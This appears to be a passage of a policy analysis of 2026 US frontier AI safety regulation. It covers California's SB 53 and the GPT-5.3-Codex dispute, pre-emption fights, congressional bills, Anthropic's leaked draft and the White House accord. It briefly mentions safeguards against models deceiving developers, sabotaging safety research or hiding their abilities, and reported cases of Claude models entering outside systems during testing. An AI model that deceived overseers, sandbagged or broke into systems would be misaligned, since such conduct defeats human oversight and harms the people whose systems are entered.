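SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, which can lead to disputes over what those rules mean. The first public dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and Sam Altman said it was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's published framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place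 before the release and alleged that the company had broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts.

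Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI had neither followed it nor changed it beforehand. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, so the company could not be sure the new one lacked that ability.

OpenAI's explanation would be stronger if the framework had clearly stated the autonomy condition before the launch. Clarifying the condition at the launch of a model that benefits from it looks like changing the rule, even if OpenAI always meant the rule that way. Ambiguity is also a weak defence under the statute, because the good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to follow the framework. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading, and the proxy tests are some evidence that the autonomy condition did not apply.

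The complaint also depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model. If OpenAI trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations, including later training, SB 53 did not require the framework to cover it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53, and its reported reply did not rely on the compute threshold. Outsiders could not easily have checked a claim that the model fell below that threshold.

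The Midas Project could not sue, because only the Attorney General can enforce the penalties. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action had become public by early December 2026, which is weak evidence either way, since prosecutors may have found no violation, may still be investigating or may never have opened a case.

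Under the Illinois law, an auditor would have to describe a dispute like this one and give the developer's rationale, though not before 2028. In California, the quickest remedy for a developer would be to make its framework clearer, but making it vaguer would also reduce its legal risk. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The main deterrent is then public embarrassment, which works best on companies that want a reputation for safety.

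### Attempts to override state law

The quickest way to remove these laws would be for Congress to pre-empt them (override them with federal law). In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators could not agree on a softer version, and on 1 July they voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

Trump turned to executive action, signing an order against "excessive" state regulation on 11 December 2025. On 9 January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi created a Justice Department task force to carry out part of it. Her memo said the group's "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*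 reports that the memo's grounds for such challenges included interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal regulations.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional or that something Congress has authorised overrides it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned clients that the Justice Department might challenge the act.

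The department's known cases have concerned other kinds of law. In April 2026 it joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado act on "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring and lending. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), the department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted efforts to increase diversity. In May, before the act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower one, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*. The suit may have hastened the change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

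In July the administration still singled out the repealed act in a new proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Another department task force, created in November, coordinates cases about the misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

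No Justice Department suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law is publicly known. The arguments used against Colorado's law would not easily apply to these laws. They do not regulate discrimination, so the equal-protection claim would have no basis. They also have little federal law to conflict with, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety and the June 2026 executive order makes its review voluntary. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

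xAI's other claims against Colorado fit somewhat better. It argued that the state was regulating conduct beyond its borders, and SB 53 is more exposed to this than the RAISE Act, which covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from other states and declined to strike down state laws merely because they affect business elsewhere. xAI also objected to compelled disclosure on free-speech grounds. That argument could reach the central duty of the frontier laws, although a company that has long published a safety framework by choice would struggle to show that the duty does it much harm.

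### One rulebook or fifty

Trump argued for the order by saying that a company needing "50 different approvals from 50 different states" could not compete with China. None of the four frontier laws requires approval of a model. The closest requirement is in New York and Illinois, where a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it may operate a frontier model. The statement gives the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, so it resembles a business registration much more than a licence.

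The argument applies better to state AI laws in general. Broadband Breakfast counted at least 38 states with laws on matters such as accountability, transparency and bias. A company that sells one chatbot nationwide may face different rules on hiring, companionship, deepfakes and children. These rules can also be unstable, as when Colorado replaced its act before it took effect. But few of these laws concern catastrophic risk, so their number is little evidence of how burdensome the frontier laws are.

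California, New York and Illinois have copied one another's frontier safety laws closely, with nearly identical wording in their definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance except for the Illinois audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are accurate, but a developer can deal with most of the differences by meeting the strictest rule on each point. For example, it can report every incident within 72 hours and use one framework in all three states.

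Some burdens on developers would remain even if the state laws were identical. Three attorneys general could interpret the same framework differently, which matters after the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, and a single breach could bring a penalty in each state. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the California law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed for large developers, and the other states did not, the same model could count as a frontier model in California but not in New York.

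Convergence also depends on each new state choosing to copy the others. Illinois copied most of the template but added the most expensive duty. Because a company cannot easily confine its safety procedures to one state, that duty will affect its work everywhere, and people in other states cannot vote out the legislators responsible. However, lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so they are not a marginal group imposing rules on the rest.

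The states present their laws as a substitute for a federal one. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom pointed to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". California and New York can accept an equivalent federal scheme for incident reports, though New York would still require copies. Illinois would accept a federal scheme in place of its whole act, but only if that scheme also required independent audits.

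The states have also acted to prevent patchworks of local rules within their own borders. SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The same reasoning is a good argument for Congress to write a single national standard. It is a much weaker argument for removing the state laws before that standard exists, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, because developers would then have owed the public no specific legal duty to publish a safety framework, follow it or report incidents.

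## Bills in Congress and the lobbying over them

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how much the government must show before it can block one. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, under which a judge would decide whether to block a model.

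### From one large draft to several bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of frontier AI models in 2025. Under their plan, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to give the Energy Department code, training data and weights on request before releasing them.

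The current House proposals grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo two outside audits a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It would also have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*), which is ten times the centre's present budget.

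The sponsors divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

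Most of the early lobbying concerned state law. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state rules on how developers build models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Some conservatives agreed with the safety groups, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called pre-emption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on state laws.

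The tech industry wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that this would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The group also asked Connecticut's governor to veto the state's AI law, but he signed it. On 19 November Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would not override stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

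### The proposals compared

The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and, for state law, also gives the November change. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues do not cover.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models; developer's revenue above $50 million | Very large models from large developers |
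| Who classifies | Thresholds in the act, which Commerce may raise | – | – | Thresholds in the act, similar to state laws | Thresholds for training size, revenue or research spending |
| Who tests | Evaluators licensed by Commerce | Independent evaluators | Government staff inside the company | Evaluators licensed by CAISI | Evaluators who certify themselves and register with Commerce |
| Who can stop a model, and on what showing | Commerce Secretary, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Regulator, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, if release seems unacceptably dangerous | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaches | Federal judge, if Commerce shows an imminent risk of mass harm |
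| Appeal | Order can be set aside, limited or suspended | – | – | – | Judge decides before any halt |
| State law | July: overrides state duties on transparency, audits and incidents. November: stricter laws survive | Stricter laws survive | Stricter laws survive | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Overrides frontier laws; states may not suspend models |

### Which models and companies the FRONTIER Act reaches

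The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size as well as by training compute. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Only a "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

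A developer must meet both figures to count as large, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would not qualify. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would still apply to it, because that power covers any developer above the compute threshold.

The compute threshold is a bigger problem. Commerce must consider better algorithms when it reviews the threshold. Those are a reason to lower it, but the July text allows the department only to raise it. If most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic disclosed in December, the Secretary could not use the emergency power against them, however dangerous they were. The AI Incident Reporting Act from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead have Commerce designate models by what they can do and give their developers seven days to report dangerous activity, according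 to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

For models above the threshold, the FRONTIER Act covers more incidents than the state laws. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, and so does any theft of the weights. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition if the models involved were above the threshold.

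### Approval before release, or proof in court

These proposals differ mainly in who has to act when the evidence is unclear. In an approval system, the developer must satisfy the regulator before releasing a model, whereas in a court system it may release the model unless the government persuades a judge to block the release.

Suppose that two weeks before a developer plans to launch a model, an outside evaluator reports that it took control of a simulated power-grid network in three of ten attempts. The developer replies that the network was badly defended and that the evaluator had switched off the safeguards that would have blocked such requests. Both statements may be true, but they don't settle whether an attacker who got past the safeguards could damage a real grid.

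Under the MONITOR Act, the model could not launch on 1 March without approval. The burden of proof would be on the developer, which might have to remove the doubt by paying for another test on a better-defended network with the safeguards switched on. If the developer ordered the new test at once and it took three weeks, the launch would slip to 8 March at the earliest, and a competitor might release its own model first.

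Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make an NSA review mandatory, with 30 days to complete it and one possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

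Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to decide whether the result amounted to an "imminent" risk of the kinds listed in the bill. If so, it would have 72 hours, until 18 February, to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have eleven days before the launch to write its own argument and persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Three successes on a simulated network with the safeguards off are weak evidence of such a risk, so the model would probably launch on time.

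The FRONTIER Act's ordinary procedure would be too slow for this case. The developer would have 14 days, until 1 March, to answer the evaluator's report, and the evaluator would have another seven to judge the answer. Nothing in that procedure would delay the launch. But the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional emergency order, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it and be reviewed afterwards. The order could, for example, block only the model's cyber functions until the developer had repeated the test, and let everything else launch on 1 March.

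The Secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so on that wording the risk must be imminent, but the harm may still be some way off. A developer would dispute this reading, but it makes the test less demanding than it sounds and an order in the power-grid case much more plausible.

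Senator Adam Schiff, the California Democrat behind the MONITOR Act, argues for strong federal powers because "a collective action problem" makes self-regulation hard for any one company to sustain, as MeriTalk reports in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. An approval system also puts the burden on the developer, which knows the most about how it built the model and its safeguards, and prevents irreversible mistakes, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

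The case for a court rests on officials' past conduct. In June 2026 Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models without explaining why, and in August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech. An official who can withhold approval can punish a company without issuing a decision that it could challenge. But a judge has no engineering staff and may have only a few days to choose between two accounts of a technical test. Requiring full proof before anything can be stopped also works poorly when the danger may be a week away.

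The FRONTIER Act deals with much of this by letting the government act first while requiring it to give written reasons, describe any corrective action that would solve the problem, and set criteria for lifting the order. But the Secretary must attach a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published no methods could skip it. The Secretary, a political appointee, may also overrule the new Under Secretary for AI security.

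All of these systems need enough competent staff to work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in June 2026, made this point about a blueprint on OpenAI's site for federal rules that relied on CAISI as the gatekeeper. The institute also questioned the blueprint's reliance on private evaluators, arguing that a government team could be faster and more independent than they are because there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine.

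The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this advice. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally, so the power-grid dispute would probably have come up long before February. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues point out that no other federal bill deals with the pace of development so directly. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

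### What developers have asked for

Anthropic backed binding rules before 2026, including California's SB 53. In a June 2026 blog post responding to Trump's executive order, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published the same month, would apply only to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic also wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported.

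On 12 September Amodei went further and published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported his fear that AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within a year, perhaps within six months. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him about the pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 14 September Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

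On 30 November Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models under a defined process. The same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". That aim is so broad that people who disagree about whether a regulator or a judge should be able to stop a launch could all support it. Altman's clearest earlier condition was that government testing should be quick and fair.

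### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October, after the company had shown it privately to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill put the June framework into legal form and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments", according to CNA. The draft was weaker than that description suggests on several points.

Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing. The draft required it but set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and would be paid by the developer. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Payment could not depend on the result, but a developer that disliked one evaluator's findings could choose another next time. The FRONTIER Act would instead require evaluators to prove their independence to get a licence, which they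 could lose if they approved inadequate safety measures.

The power to block was also narrow. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The risk reportedly had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would apparently not qualify, though the FRONTIER Act would cover it.

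The sharpest contrast was over state authority. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", but the draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department would never have been able to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes this rigidity one of its main complaints, since only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

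The critics also praised parts of the draft. Hashim preferred it to the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model and the risks of automated AI research. Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's recent history probably explains much of the draft. The draft would have barred every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would have needed a judge's approval. If that rule had applied in June, and had covered export controls, Commerce could not have shut down Fable 5 with a letter. It would have had to defend its view of the jailbreak in court, where Anthropic could have shown that other companies' models produced the same output. It is legitimate to want a chance to contest such a decision, but written reasons and a quick appeal can provide one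 without requiring the government to prove its case first.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested, but did not promise, that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's statement of 30 November is consistent with a stronger bill, but its phrase "a defined process" could also describe the process in the leaked draft.

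### Whether the leading developers want rules that hurt their rivals

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Critics of the leading AI developers usually mean a version in which a large company welcomes expensive rules because its smaller competitors can't afford them.

The timing is some evidence that commercial interests influenced the companies' safety warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models at about the time those models were undercutting them on price. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Firefox maker Mozilla that open-weight models had narrowed their lag behind the leading closed American models to just over four months by September. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, called the timing of the calls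 for slower development "very suspicious", though she thought the companies also had real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, also thought many of the safety views were sincere but warned against letting companies form "a safety cartel".

The political spending is weaker evidence. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political action committee that supports AI safety, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The gift shows that he wants influence over the rules but not which rules he wants, because a committee that campaigns for strict regulation could raise Anthropic's costs as well as its rivals'. The trade association has mostly lobbied for fewer rules.

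The thresholds are the best evidence against the charge. Suppose the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties cost each covered company $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year would pay 0.1% of it, while a company just over the revenue threshold, with $5 billion over three years, would pay about 3%, which gives the larger company a real advantage. But the smaller company must also be spending at least $3.3 billion a year on AI to be covered, so the duties would add about 1.5% to that spending. A start-up would pay nothing towards them. Such a rule seems unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

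Anthropic's thresholds give the critics a little more support. Its framework covers companies that meet either the revenue test or the spending test, so it would reach a well-funded rival with no sales. But the FRONTIER Act leaves such a company uncovered, and a regulator acting in good faith might choose the same rule to close that gap. Anthropic also says that its proposal to lower the compute threshold to 10^25 would burden it more than most of its competitors.

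Trump's former adviser David Sacks argued that the lower compute line would favour the richest laboratories, whereas Trump said that regulation could bankrupt the industry's leaders. These accusations are difficult to reconcile. A rule could be expensive for everybody and still hurt small companies most, but a company would not seek an advantage through a rule it expected to bankrupt it.

A different kind of capture fits the leaked draft better. Weak rules can serve an industry, especially if they also prevent others from writing stronger ones. The draft's self-certified evaluators, lack of any power to update the standards, and ban on state action would have helped every large developer, whatever the effect on small ones. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.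 His view is consistent with the text, and equally consistent with Anthropic having just lost two models for 18 days.

### The request for antitrust relief

Competing developers that agree to slow down or hold back products may be breaking antitrust law, so some people in the industry have asked for an exemption or a safe harbour for cooperation on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in mid-September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies might be using safety to keep competitors out.

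Other current and former officials were also doubtful, according to Mondaq. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a specific concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

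In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies sharing technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law. This is a precedent for AI developers exchanging details of a new jailbreak, which is much the same thing. The 2014 statement does not cover an agreement between developers to hold back a model until a certain date, which would limit what their customers can buy. A bipartisan bill from July would allow more sharing of information about security threats, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

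Guidance would not remove all the risk for developers, because it describes only how federal officials intend to use their discretion. Private companies and state attorneys general could still sue, and only Congress can create a new exemption. Developers can therefore fairly argue that reassuring remarks from officials are not enough, at least for an agreement about pace.

Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could slow development without such an agreement by setting limits on the growth of capabilities. Companies would be obeying the law and would not need to bargain with their rivals. They would lose control over the limits, and officials could check that the limits did not simply protect the leading companies.

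How the leading developers respond to that option would be good evidence of their motives. A company worried mainly about safety should prefer a public limit to a private agreement, because the limit would also bind competitors that refused to join, while one worried mainly about competition should prefer the agreement. Other useful evidence would include whether developers support independent evaluators in private drafts as well as in public essays, which bills their lobbyists try to weaken, and whether they still want strict rules if cheap rivals fall behind. If a law passes, the number of new companies reaching the frontier and their compliance costs would be a more direct test.

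### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

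Those majorities can pass a bill through the House, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor in early December. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI, which would take work away from their committees.

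Even a bill that passed quickly would take time to have much effect. If the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 July 2027, most of its measures would start on 1 January 2029, though the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers almost immediately. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have until late December 2027 to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an evaluator.

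## Voluntary commitments and how they are enforced

Without a federal law on frontier AI safety, the Trump administration has asked developers for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord has no legal force of its own, but a company that broke it could still face a consumer-protection case, a private lawsuit or sanctions under other laws.

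### What the companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

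Some commentators call the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) identifies as its subtitle. The name does not refer to a second agreement or add any duties.

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord, which describes four "layers of controls and audits" but sets no dates for them. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

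| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for the controls by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
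| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, a wider range than the cyber capabilities named in the June executive order on pre-release review. They also apply during training, when no release is being considered.

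The promise about hacking is a response to the summer's testing incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported a fourth case of Claude models entering outside systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to outside evaluation, so the accord changed more for the administration. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development.

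### What the accord leaves open

The accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but does not define a frontier model. An executive order signed the same day directed Trump's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). The administration uses that term for AI in general, so such a definition would not settle which models are frontier models.

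One advantage of the accord not defining "frontier model" is that it may cover models that the state laws miss. Most of the 2026 Claude models may fall below those laws' compute threshold, but Anthropic could hardly claim that its leading models are not frontier models in the ordinary sense. However, a company can decide for itself that a smaller or specialised model does not count, and the accord gives nobody the job of correcting that decision.

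The accord also does not name anyone to judge whether a company's controls are "robust". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company picks its own auditor. Reports go to a committee of the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish them, whereas Illinois will require publication.

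The December dates partly fix this, because outsiders should be able to find out in January whether each company has formed a team and hired an auditor. They will learn less about the results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the deadlines is also awkward. A company must hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check, and its board committee could review compliance before the auditor reports.

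The accord contains no penalties, and it lists what companies "should" do, which leaves a reluctant company some room not to comply. A regulator would rely on the firmer closing passage, which reads "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies can "define what counts as safety". She is largely right about the first layer, where each company writes its own standards. The second and fourth layers may do more, because they determine who inside the company hears about a problem. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face break-in. If the board had been willing to listen, an internal team that reported directly to a board committee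 might have got those concerns heard.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The 2026 accord resembles commitments that the Biden White House obtained in July 2023 from seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on their models' abilities. Other companies joined later.

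Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Because the study relied on public evidence, a company that secured its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also have scored zero. The low average is therefore clearer evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. The accord could have the same problem, since companies are allowed to keep their audit reports private.

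At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promise to publish was easy to check, and many companies kept it. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the resulting policies and found common elements, such as plans for internal and external oversight, but substantial differences. Nvidia and Cohere emphasised risks in particular fields of use, while xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores.

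The promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because outsiders seldom know when a company has reached its own threshold. OpenAI's decision to slow GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is good evidence that such a policy can affect a release, but it is one case, and OpenAI made it public itself.

LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland.

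### How a promise can become binding

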